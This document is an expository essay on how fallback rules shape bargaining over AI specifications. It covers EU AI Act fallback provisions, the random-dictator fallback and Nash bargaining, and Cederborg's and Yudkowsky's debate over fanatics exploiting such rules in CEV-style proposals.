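
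### When today's agreement is tomorrow's fallback

Oregon's safety net also shows that a status quo can move. Each year's budget became the minimum for the following year if voters rejected the next proposal. An AI specification would often work the same way, because the parties will want to revise it as the technology changes. If they can't agree, the old specification stays in force.

Using the status quo as the fallback can preserve an advantage after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the parties with fallbacks of 30 and 10 agree on 60 and 40, and the first party's fallback was higher because it owned a rival system. A few years later, that system is obsolete, so each party would get 10 without any agreement. Better technology has also raised the total to 140. The parties would get 70 each if they bargained afresh, but they get 80 and 60 if the old agreement is the fallback.

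A party that expects its position to improve therefore has a reason to put off signing or to insist on a short contract. The old specification can also stay in force after new evidence shows that it is dangerous for the residents, because an operator that still finds it convenient can decline to revise it.

The parties could include an expiry date, after which the original fallback returns. Romer and Rosenthal warned about a similar idea in 1978, when the US Congress was considering "sunset" laws meant to eliminate waste by making government programmes justify their whole budgets every five years. If a programme is too important to close, a fallback of zero lets the agency demand more money, so a fallback above zero may control spending better. An expiry date on an AI specification carries the same risk if the system has become hard to do without, because the party that drafts the replacement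 can then ask for a great deal.

Oregon's safety net had the opposite weakness. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an official never proposes less than the reversion. So if last year's budget was already larger than most voters wanted, they couldn't shrink it by voting no, and only inflation would reduce its real value.

### Fallbacks in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers can specify in advance what happens if negotiations fail, as the EU's AI Act does in several places. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which companies, consumer groups and national delegations negotiate in European standards bodies. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

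If there is no standard, the European Commission may write its own "common specifications" under *Article 41*, which carry the same presumption. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no published standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period. Companies may use another technical solution if they can show it is at least as good. Once a standard is published, the Commission must repeal the specifications it replaces.

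Article 56(9) provides a similar fallback for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers and others were to draw up a code of practice by 2 May 2025. As *Article 56 codes of practice* sets out, the Commission could impose common rules if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the EU's AI Office found it inadequate.

The amendment of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed neither provision. It did rewrite Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which was in the earlier version reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The amendment also reworded but kept the Act's fallback for codes on labelling AI-generated content, under which the Commission may adopt common rules if it considers a code inadequate.

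The Commission has not needed to use the fallback in Article 56(9). The code for general-purpose models appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed it on 1 August, one day before the deadline, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. This timing is what we would expect if the fallback encouraged agreement, but it doesn't prove that it did, since the developers had other reasons to want a code.

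The standards for high-risk systems ran late, yet the Commission seems not to have used Article 41 either. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026, including a small group to complete six of the most delayed drafts. Several standards were later not expected until April 2027, and the Commission began drafting interim guidelines, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. In October 2026, the Commission announced the publication of the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

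The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were missing. A company that expected common specifications to be the fallback would have been wrong, because it got more time under the old rules instead. Even when a fallback is written into law, companies still have to forecast what will happen, since legislators can change the law. If companies expect a postponement whenever standards are late, postponement is their real fallback, and those that dislike the new duties have less reason to agree on standards quickly.

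Bargaining also depends on who writes the fallback. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), notes that ten sectoral EU laws already provide for common specifications and that the Commission wants to extend them to sixteen more. Without standards, companies often have to pay for expensive outside assessments, so they need an alternative. But the brief warns that the procedure for drafting common specifications is unclear, and that the Commission might start using them in place of negotiated standards. A regulator that prefers its own rules has less reason to help the negotiations succeed.

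### Making the fallback unattractive on purpose

A "penalty default" is a legal fallback that lawmakers or courts make unattractive so that the parties will negotiate their own terms. In the United States, for example, courts generally won't enforce a written contract for the sale of goods that leaves out the quantity. Most buyers and sellers want a contract they can enforce, so they have a strong reason to state the quantity.

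The AI Act's common specifications could work as a penalty default, but only for companies that would dislike the Commission's rules. The code on labelling AI-generated content involves a milder penalty. The European Commission explains that a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and national authorities then judge whether those means are adequate.

A penalty default works only if everyone who can block an agreement dislikes the default. A moratorium on AI control of the grid penalises the operator but suits many residents, who could then hold out for strict rules. A designer who wants to put pressure on both sides without favouring either can lower each side's fallback in proportion to what that side stands to gain from an agreement. In the grid example, lowering the operator's fallback from 70 to 66.7 and the residents' from 10 to 0 leaves the Nash solution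 at (83.3, 50), because the residents' fallback falls three times as far as the operator's and they stood to gain three times as much.

A designer who does this gives up the main advantages of the status quo. The fallback is no longer what would have happened anyway, and a party can end up worse off than before the talks. The penalty also has to take effect if negotiations fail, or nobody will believe in it next time. All 111 Oregon districts in the 1971 sample eventually passed a budget, but officials proposed larger budgets where the alternative was closing the schools.

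## A randomly chosen dictator as the fallback

A status quo fallback favours whoever is well placed when the talks begin. A designer who wants to avoid this can use the random-dictator fallback, which gives each stakeholder the utility it would expect if a randomly chosen stakeholder chose the specification alone. The designer can calculate these expected utilities without holding a lottery.

### Delegates who expect a lottery

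The idea came to AI safety from moral philosophy, where the parties are moral theories instead of people. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

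Delegates with 60% of the seats would win every ordinary vote, but the false belief that they have a 40% chance of losing gives them a reason to offer the minority something. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works out the proposal in more detail. In its example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that adds vertebrates, 10% to one that adds all animals, and 20% to a ban on eating pork. A lottery over the theories' favourite dishes would give pork pie a 40% chance. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on the curry, which is the first choice of few but is not strongly opposed by any.

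They admit that members of a real parliament would see through the trick. Stakeholders in an AI system would too, so the designer's two honest options are to hold a real lottery if the talks fail or to use the lottery only to calculate the fallback.

The second option appeared in a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One participant suggested that if the delegates made no deals, the result would be a lottery over the theories' favourite options, weighted by credence in each theory, and that this lottery was the natural fallback for a Nash bargain.

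### Three fallbacks for moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the parliament with the Nash formula and used the credences as bargaining weights. Moral theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the fallback as something to choose for the quality of the decisions it leads to. They list three candidates:

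- **The anti-utopia point**, which gives each theory its lowest available utility, either among all the options or only among those on the Pareto frontier.
- **The random dictator point**, which is the expected result of a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory.
- **An exogenous point**, which doesn't depend on how the theories rate the available options. Examples are doing nothing, or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

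They don't settle on one, but they do give a reason for caution about the first. Abdullah, who runs a grant programme, is torn between a theory on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do. He has four applications:

| Grant | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
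| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are a hopeless application, so they shouldn't affect the choice among the others. But suppose Abdullah finds the two theories equally likely and sets the fallback at the worst of all the options. Adding the rat experiments then moves the fallback from (10, 0) to (−50, 0), and the Nash solution switches from disease eradication to cash transfers. Using only the options on the Pareto frontier avoids this. So does the random dictator, because neither theory ranks the rat experiments first, and the fallback is therefore (15, 5) with or without them. The solution is then a lottery with a 78% chance of disease eradication and a 22% chance of the leaflets, worth (16.1, 7).

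The 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining between theories was worse than maximising expected moral value. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), calls this an open question.

### Dalrymple's proposal, step by step

Dalrymple (2023) applied the idea to AI in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. The last of his thirteen problems is that any plan for using powerful AI to make the world safe should come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. He argued for this on ethical grounds, and also because engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. His one-sentence solution is for the designer to accept different world models and specifications from all stakeholders, and search for a Nash bargaining solution with the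 random dictator as the fallback.

Suppose hospitals, factories and households have each submitted a model and a specification for an AI that will run a power grid. The calculation could go like this:

1. **Optimise for each stakeholder alone.** Find the policy that the hospitals' model and specification rate highest, ignoring everyone else. Do the same for the factories and the households.
2. **Score every policy for every stakeholder.** Use each stakeholder's own model and specification to rate the other two policies as well.
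3. **Average over the lottery.** Each stakeholder has a one-in-three chance of being the dictator, so its fallback is its average score for the three policies.
4. **Search for joint gains.** Look for the policy, or mixture of policies, with the largest product of gains over the fallback.

| Policy | Hospitals | Factories | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for hospitals | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Best for factories | 20 | 100 | 20 |
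| Best for households | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| **Average (the fallback)** | **60** | **40** | **50** |
| First compromise | 85 | 70 | 75 |
| Second compromise | 90 | 60 | 80 |

If the search finds only these two compromises, the product of the gains is 18,750 for the first and 18,000 for the second. The best choice is to use the first compromise two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Every party then gains 26.7 points on average, and the product is about 18,960.

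With *n* stakeholders, steps 1 and 2 require *n* searches and *n*² scores. With a thousand stakeholders, that is a million scores, although a designer could estimate the averages from a random sample of dictators.

Ties between a party's favourite policies are a more awkward problem. Suppose the hospitals care only about their own power supply. Many policies may then be perfect for them, including some that shut down the factories for no reason, and the factories' fallback depends on which of these the search happens to find. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random dictator point isn't well defined in such cases. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies a rule that would help when people simply like or dislike each option. Each person controls an equal share of the probability, which goes to the option she likes that has the most support overall. Nobody has a reason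 to lie about what she likes, and a group of like-minded people still has influence in proportion to its size.

### What the lottery offers each party

The lottery gives each stakeholder an equal chance of being chosen without requiring anyone to compare the stakeholders' utilities. The designer also doesn't need to forecast what would happen if talks collapsed, because the calculation uses only the models and specifications that the stakeholders submitted.

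The lottery also doesn't directly reward present wealth or position, so a company can't improve its fallback by deploying a system just before the talks. In the earlier grid-controller example, the operator gets 75 points under the lottery, compared with 83.3 when its existing system is the fallback. But a party that would do better under the status quo may refuse to take part unless someone can force it to.

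Every party has a 1/*n* chance of its best outcome, so its fallback is at least 1/*n* of the way from its worst outcome to its best. For three stakeholders, this is a third of the range. In practice the fallback is often higher, because a policy designed for one party usually has some value for others. But among eight billion people, 1/*n* is practically nothing, and a person's fallback depends almost entirely on how other people's favourite policies would treat her. Cederborg objected to Dalrymple's proposal for this reason, since some people might want to use the AI to hurt others.

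### The midpoint result

When the lottery is the fallback, nobody can get less than the lottery is worth to them. The Nash solution gives a similar guarantee even when the fallback is something else, a property economists call midpoint domination. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, in *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, trace it to papers by Sobel and Thomson in 1981. According to de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Moulin showed in 1983 that the Nash solution is the only formula that picks a single outcome, has this property and gives the same result when rejected options are removed.

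Under the Nash solution, each of the *n* parties gains at least 1/*n* of what it would gain as a dictator who could choose any outcome that leaves everyone else with at least their fallback. This holds for any fallback *d*.

The proof is short. Let *s* be the Nash solution and *u* any other feasible outcome. Suppose the parties move a tiny fraction *t* of the way from *s* to *u*, which they can do by using a lottery. Party *i*'s gain then changes by a proportion *t*(*u<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*)/(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>i</sub>*). For a small enough step, the proportional change in the product is the sum of these changes, and it can't be positive because *s* already has the largest product. So

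$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i - s_i}{s_i - d_i} \le 0, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i - d_i}{s_i - d_i} \le n$$

Let *u* be the outcome that party 1 would choose as dictator. No party does worse than its fallback under *u*, so no term in the second sum is negative and party 1's term is at most *n*. Party 1's gain under the Nash solution is therefore at least 1/*n* of its gain as dictator. The same argument applies to every other party. If the parties have bargaining weights that add up to 1, each party's weight replaces 1/*n* in its bound.

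This guarantee equals the value of the lottery if every dictator would leave the others with only their fallbacks. If some dictators would leave the others with more, the lottery is worth more than the guarantee, and it can be worth more to a party than the Nash solution. De Clippel gives an example with a fallback of (0, 0), where the parties can have (1, 1), (2, 0) or any mixture of the two. The Nash solution is (1, 1). As dictator, the first party would choose (2, 0), and the second would choose (1, 1), because it can never get more than 1. The lottery is therefore worth 1.5 to the first party, compared with 1 under the Nash solution. A designer who wants to promise everybody at least the value of the lottery should use the lottery itself as the fallback. In this example, neither party could then gain without the other losing, so the solution is the lottery.

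*Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* points out that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also does at least as well as the lottery for every party under the usual conditions. Raiffa's older formula uses the lottery repeatedly. It treats the lottery's average result as a partial agreement, makes that the new fallback, and runs another lottery in which the dictator must give every party at least that much. This repeats until the result reaches the Pareto frontier.

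### Voting with a real lottery

A group can also hold the lottery only if it fails to agree. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose that each voter submit a "consensus" ballot and a "fall-back" ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the group draws one fall-back ballot at random and adopts the option on it.

Suppose three voters each value their own favourite at 100, the other two voters' favourites at 0 and a compromise at 60. If the group drew one ordinary ballot at random, nobody would have a reason to name the compromise, because a voter whose ballot was drawn would get whatever she had named. With two ballots, everyone can name the compromise on the first and their favourite on the second. A voter who breaks the consensus swaps a guaranteed 60 for a lottery over the three favourites, which is worth 33 to her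 on average. Heitzig and Simmons prove that if everyone prefers some option to the lottery, naming it on all the consensus ballots is a very stable equilibrium, meaning that voters have no reason to depart from it.

The method is easier to use than the Nash formula because voters don't have to report utilities, only judge whether a proposal is better than the lottery. But it doesn't say which compromise they should name when there are several. Also, a single voter who values the compromise at only 30 will force the draw, which is a serious weakness in a large group. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) uses simulations to compare voting methods, including one based on partial consensus.

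### Who gets a ticket

Designers have to decide who is in the lottery. Dalrymple's post mentions all citizens but also refers to engineers and governments as stakeholders. If every citizen and every government has one ticket, the governments have almost no influence. If only governments have tickets, Iceland is as likely to be chosen as India. Designers also have to decide whether to include children, people in other countries and people who aren't born yet.

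Adding a stakeholder changes everyone else's fallback when the fallback is a randomly chosen dictator, but not when it is the status quo. In the example with hospitals, factories and households, suppose a fourth party joins whose favourite policy is worth nothing to the other three. Their fallbacks drop from 60, 40 and 50 to 45, 30 and 37.5.

Equal chances don't produce equal fallbacks either. The hospitals start from 60 partly because the households' favourite policy also suits them. The factories start from 40 because neither of the other parties wants anything similar to what the factories want. One defence is that widely shared interests should have more influence, but parties with unusual interests then bargain from a weaker position.

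A party can also gain by splitting into several stakeholders. Suppose two parties can reach any pair of utilities on the curve *x*² + *y*² = 1, so each can have 1 if the other gets 0. With one ticket each, they both end up with 0.71. Then the first party registers nine subsidiaries as separate stakeholders that share its preferences.

| What the nine entries affect | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
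| Only the lottery | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Only the bargaining weights, with a fallback of (0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Giving each stakeholder both a lottery ticket and a place in the Nash product counts the subsidiaries twice, which leaves the second party worse off. Participants in the LessWrong discussion debated whether a theory with more credence should get both more tickets and more weight in the product. The figures are the same if the nine entries are nine different people who happen to agree, so the question also matters for real minorities.

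Splitting has no effect if each group's total share is fixed in advance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that under their formula, dividing the credence in one theory between two identical copies changes nothing, because two factors with exponents *a* and *b* have the same product as one factor with exponent *a* + *b*. But no credence determines an organisation's share, so somebody has to decide how large it should be. Giving tickets only to individual people avoids this problem, since a person can't split.

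### Attitudes to risk

A lottery is worth less to cautious people. Suppose two people bargain over £100, and either would take it all as dictator. One cares only about the average amount he gets, while the other's utility is the square root of her money, so an even chance of £100 is worth the same to her as a certain £25. With the lottery as the fallback, the Nash solution gives her £37 and him £63. She gets less mainly because the Nash solution tends to give less to cautious parties whatever the fallback. If both got nothing without an agreement, she would get only £33.

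The formula can also recommend a gamble when people want a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is torn between giving to the poor and giving to animal charities. If each theory's utility rises in proportion to the money spent on its cause, the formula rates splitting his budget equally as just as good as tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss. Stakeholders in an AI system might likewise object to a coin toss between two extreme specifications, even if the expected utilities were fair.

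If the choice is hard to reverse, a different lottery may be a better fallback. Bogomolnaia and colleagues ask how well a procedure protects each person if everyone else acts against her. Suppose three people are choosing among six options. With a simple random dictator, each person is guaranteed only a one-third chance of her best option and may get her worst otherwise. If each person first strikes out one option and the group then draws at random from the rest, each can avoid her worst option but can't count on getting either of her top two.

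If a stakeholder considers one specification a disaster worth 0 and values the other five at 90 to 100, the random dictator guarantees her about 33 points and the veto guarantees at least 90. If she values only her favourite, the random dictator still guarantees 33 but the veto guarantees nothing. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think vetoes suit decisions such as an expensive infrastructure project or a lifetime appointment, while the random dictator suits cases where people can take turns. An AI specification could be either kind of decision. They intend these methods for small committees with more options than people, not for political elections.

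### When interests are directly opposed

A random dictator leaves nothing to bargain over if one side's gain is always the other side's loss. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) describes a town evenly divided between two projects. Each resident gets a utility of 1 from the project she supports and 0 from the other. If everyone has the same budget of artificial money to spend on the chances of each project, the result is an even lottery between the two. A random dictator produces the same lottery, which is already on the Pareto frontier, so the Nash formula can't improve on it.

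Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if two theories rank the only two options in opposite orders, and the fallback is the worst case for each theory, then the Nash solution is the random-dictator lottery. So in a simple two-way conflict, the worst-case and random-dictator fallbacks give the same result, a lottery between the two specifications.

Parties have more room for a deal if they bargain over several issues together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two moral theories that disagree on both questions. The donation matters more under one theory, and the killing matters more under the other. If she applies the formula to each question separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected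 result is worth 0 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she treats them as one decision, she refuses to kill and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both.

Stakeholders should therefore negotiate the clauses of an AI specification together where they can. But Newberry and Ord warn that a single decision covering everything would be too complicated to work out. So in practice someone has to divide the agenda, and how they divide it can change the result.

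The parties could divide the resources instead of the chances of being chosen. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone who is unsure which charity is best should give to each in proportion to her credence in the theory that recommends it. A similar fallback for an AI system would let each stakeholder control a share of the computing time or the budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues show how dividing resources can go wrong when the parties work against each other. A donor who splits her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme may achieve nothing, even though buying mosquito nets would be better than that according to both of the theories she is torn between.

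Dividing the resource can go even more badly wrong when it is useful only as a whole. In their mining example, ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft and twenty canaries in another as the water rises. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Leaving both open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, but using half the bricks on each shaft kills them all. One theory counts every animal equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. The random-dictator lottery is worth 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second, while leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9. The Nash solution from that fallback therefore leaves both open. Dividing the bricks is worth nothing under either theory. A grid controller may be similar, since running half the grid on one party's policy and half on another's could cause failures that neither policy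 would cause alone.

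## When some parties want to harm others

If the fallback is a randomly chosen dictator, that person could be someone who wants other people to suffer. When the dictator would control a very capable AI, even a small chance of such a dictator can make the fallback terrible for everyone else, and they will concede a lot to avoid it.

Thomas Cederborg raised this problem in 2023 against the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV as a plan in which a superintelligent AI would do what people would broadly agree on wanting if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The parliamentary version handles disagreements through a form of Bostrom's moral parliament whose delegates represent living people instead of moral theories.

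### Fanatics and heretics

In Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), a small group of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as it can. They sincerely believe this is right and aren't threatening it as a tactic. Cederborg assumes every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from misreading what people want.

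The delegates have to bargain as if a randomly drawn vote will decide the outcome. The heretics' delegates therefore see a small chance of the maximum punishment. The fanatics will give up that chance only in return for a large chance of a lesser punishment, so the heretics' best move is to vote for the lesser punishment themselves. If one person in 100 is a fanatic, the heretics may prefer a guaranteed punishment to the draw, as long as it is less than about a hundredth as bad as the maximum. The lesser punishment can still be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse.

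Dropping the pretence of a random vote would remove the fanatics' leverage but, as Cederborg points out, it would also leave minorities unprotected. One reviewer of the post added that the problem can arise without astronomical stakes, for example when five people are dividing up cake and spankings and one of them is a sadist.

### Yudkowsky's calculation

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work. Suppose that 1% of people would use the AI to create a hell for everyone else, and that the other 99% would create a heaven. Compared with nothing at all, heaven is worth +1 to each member of the majority and hell is worth −100. With a random dictator as the fallback, each of them can expect

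$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1 = -0.01$$

Although 99 dictators in 100 would create a heaven, the majority's fallback is slightly worse than nothing. The majority would therefore gain from making almost any concession, even giving the fanatics every resource in exchange for leaving everyone else alone. Yudkowsky concluded that this is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

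The same entry earlier presented the influence of minorities with strong feelings as an advantage. A few people who care deeply about animals could stop the AI from allowing cruelty to them, because hardly anyone else would gain much from the cruelty. But the mechanism works just as well for a few people who strongly want to be cruel.

The majority would accept no less than −0.01, but the bargain may give them more. Yudkowsky was discussing the parliament, but we can also apply the Nash solution to his numbers. Suppose there are 100 people, one of them a fanatic, and each person has one factor in the product. If the fanatic's values are the exact reverse of everyone else's, any change that helps the others hurts him. The fallback is then already on the Pareto frontier, so the others get −0.01 and lose the whole value of heaven.

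A fanatic who also wants something harmless leaves more room for a deal. Suppose he values hell for the others at 2, owning all the world's resources at 1, and owning nothing at 0. The others' utility falls linearly from 1 if he owns nothing to 0 if he owns everything. The table shows what share of the resources the Nash solution gives him.

| Utility of hell to each of the others | Their fallback | Fanatic's share of resources |
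|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 3% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% |

If he were only greedy, and as dictator would take everything but hurt no one, he would get 1%. With Yudkowsky's numbers he gets three times as much, which is unfair but far less than the entire future. He gets everything if hell is bad enough. He could also get everything with hell at −100 if he could make a single final offer, because the others would be better off accepting an offer of nothing than entering the lottery.

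Cederborg's replies to comments on the 2023 post describe the same pattern. In one example, Steve wants everyone else punished but will settle for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. The more severe the punishment he wants, the larger his bonus. Steve therefore benefits from his hatred under the rule, even if the AI never harms anyone.

One commenter objected that these results depend on unbounded utilities. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the lesser and maximum punishments may be almost equally bad, and nobody would accept the lesser one for certain to avoid a small chance of the maximum. The commenter compared the argument to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Cederborg answered that a one in a hundred chance, or even one in a thousand, isn't tiny in that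 sense. He also expects a clever AI to find a maximum punishment much worse than anything a person could imagine.

The objection has some force, because the fanatic's share depends heavily on how bad hell is compared with how good heaven is. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, he would get 2%. But another of Cederborg's examples doesn't need two vastly different punishments. In it, the fanatics offer to spare the heretics who agree to convert, provided they vote to punish those who won't. Heretics who don't mind converting then have a reason to abandon the others.

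### Limiting what the dictator may choose

Cederborg raised the objection against Dalrymple's proposal in 2024. Dalrymple replied that he meant the random dictator to choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. Hurting heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so a fanatical dictator couldn't choose it.

The clarified proposal therefore has two baselines. The world without superintelligence sets a minimum for each person, and the fallback is the average of what the possible dictators would choose if they had to leave nobody below that minimum. In the example behind the table, suppose no superintelligence is worth 0 to everyone. The fanatic's best permitted choice is then to take all the resources and hurt nobody. The others' fallback rises to 0.99, and the Nash solution gives him 1% in every row, however bad hell would have been.

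This is a big improvement, but it protects only the people whose utilities count. Cederborg imagines a negotiation between only two people, Bob and Dave. Bob wants heretics to suffer and thinks that half of humanity are heretics. Dave is an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. They could agree to make the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better. Both would count this as an improvement, and the heretics wouldn't have a say. To prevent such deals, the designer has to guarantee everyone a minimum, which also gives everyone a veto.

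### Two people can leave nothing to agree on

Cederborg replied to Dalrymple that this veto could rule out every possible agreement. Suppose Bob believes a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects this duty. One of the heretics would rather have no superintelligence than be punished. Any outcome with a superintelligence is then worse for either Bob or the heretic than having none, so there is no Pareto improvement.

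Cederborg gives a more extreme case in which two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, disagree about who is a heretic. Everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, so any improvement in anybody's life makes one of them worse off. Two such people in a population of eight billion are enough to rule out every Pareto improvement.

A commenter on Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) offered a counterexample. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake. One button produces up to 20 more cakes, and another produces torture. The heretics want cake and no torture. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he gets and each unit of torture the heretics suffer, but loses a point for each cake a heretic gets. If all 20 new cakes are made, and the fanatic gets 11 and each heretic gets one, then each heretic gains a point and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, so everyone is better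 off without any torture.

The commenter admitted that this split isn't especially fair. If the fanatic didn't mind the others having cake, an equal split would give him 2, so his grudge gets him nine extra cakes. Dalrymple's clarified rule would produce the same split. A fanatical dictator would take all 20 cakes, for a gain of 20. A heretic dictator could keep only 10, because he would have to give the fanatic the other 10 as compensation. If all ten people are equally likely to be the dictator, each heretic's expected gain is 1 and the fanatic's is 2. The 11-and-one split gives them those same gains, and no other split would make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

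The commenter argued that, in general, Pareto improvements exist if the gains from an agreement are larger than people's desire to make each other worse off. Fanatics and heretics already trade, which suggests that this is often true. In the cake example, it stays true even if the fanatic loses two points for each heretic's cake. Six heretics could have a cake each, so the fanatic would lose 12 points, and he could have the remaining 14 cakes.

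But Bob objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, however much the AI gives him. In the cake example, this would be like losing 25 points from any use of the cake button that left the heretics unpunished, rather than losing a little for each cake a heretic gets. There are only 20 cakes, so nothing could make up for the loss. Bob's dislike only has to be larger than anything the others could offer him, not infinite.

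The empty set is a problem with the minimum itself, so changing the Nash formula or the lottery wouldn't help. It is an extreme version of the veto that any status quo fallback gives a party that likes things as they are. The result is much less frightening than hell, since the AI does nothing. But if the designers ignore a few vetoes to avoid it, they have to decide whose, and the people they ignore lose the protection that the minimum was supposed to give them.

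### Would such preferences survive reflection?

CEV counts what people would want after learning more and thinking longer, so hatred might disappear before the bargaining began. The commenter who proposed the cake example gave several reasons to expect this. Heretics already go unpunished without superintelligence, so it seems odd for Bob to object to an AI for not punishing them. Bob also puts up with ordinary trade that benefits heretics. And if everyone knew the truth about the universe, the idea of heresy might stop making sense.

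Cederborg replied that Bob cares about who is in charge as well as who suffers. Many people would call someone unethical for watching a serious crime without bothering to phone the police, even if he did good things afterwards. Bob judges the AI the same way, and doesn't want anyone unethical to control the future. Cederborg thinks such a simple moral reaction could easily survive reflection, and it has to survive in only one person.

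The commenter put the chance that such people leave no Pareto improvement at 20%, but warned that the estimate was neither stable nor precise. The commenter also gave a 50% chance that some improvements wouldn't offend such people at all. For example, the delegates might create many AIs of roughly human ability that each made the world better without deciding its fate. Cederborg answered that creating those AIs would itself decide the fate of the world, so Bob would still object.

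In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from the informed ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. But he argues that once the facts are settled, psychological drives rather than reason determine what people want. If he is right, someone who hates heretics because he thinks they spread disease would stop hating them if he were better informed, but someone whose hatred doesn't depend on a factual mistake might not.

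So reflection would probably reduce the number of fanatics without eliminating them. This helps a lot with a random dictator, because a smaller group is less likely to win the draw. In Yudkowsky's example, if only one person in 10,000 still wanted to create hell, the majority's fallback would rise from −0.01 to about 0.99. Having fewer fanatics helps much less with the veto, since one is enough to use it.

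Later in the discussion, the commenter agreed that Bob's objection leaves no Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, and suggested a different minimum, a world where the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could no longer complain about the AI's existence, because it would exist either way. Cederborg then invented Bob2, who objects only when the AI acts, because he doesn't think an idle AI is in charge of anything. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob. It seems possible to imagine someone who would object to any given minimum, but that doesn't show that such a person exists.

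The commenter also cited survey results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20% agreed that they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two. Respondents didn't have to act on these answers. And someone who would trade one punch for two would, like the fanatic in the cake example, accept a good enough deal. The answers are therefore better evidence that spite is common than that anyone would refuse every deal.

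### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg proposes filtering the preferences before the delegates bargain. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approved of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone else. A fanatic who won the draw could still use the AI for his other purposes, but the AI would disregard his wish to hurt heretics, so the heretics would have no reason to make concessions to him.

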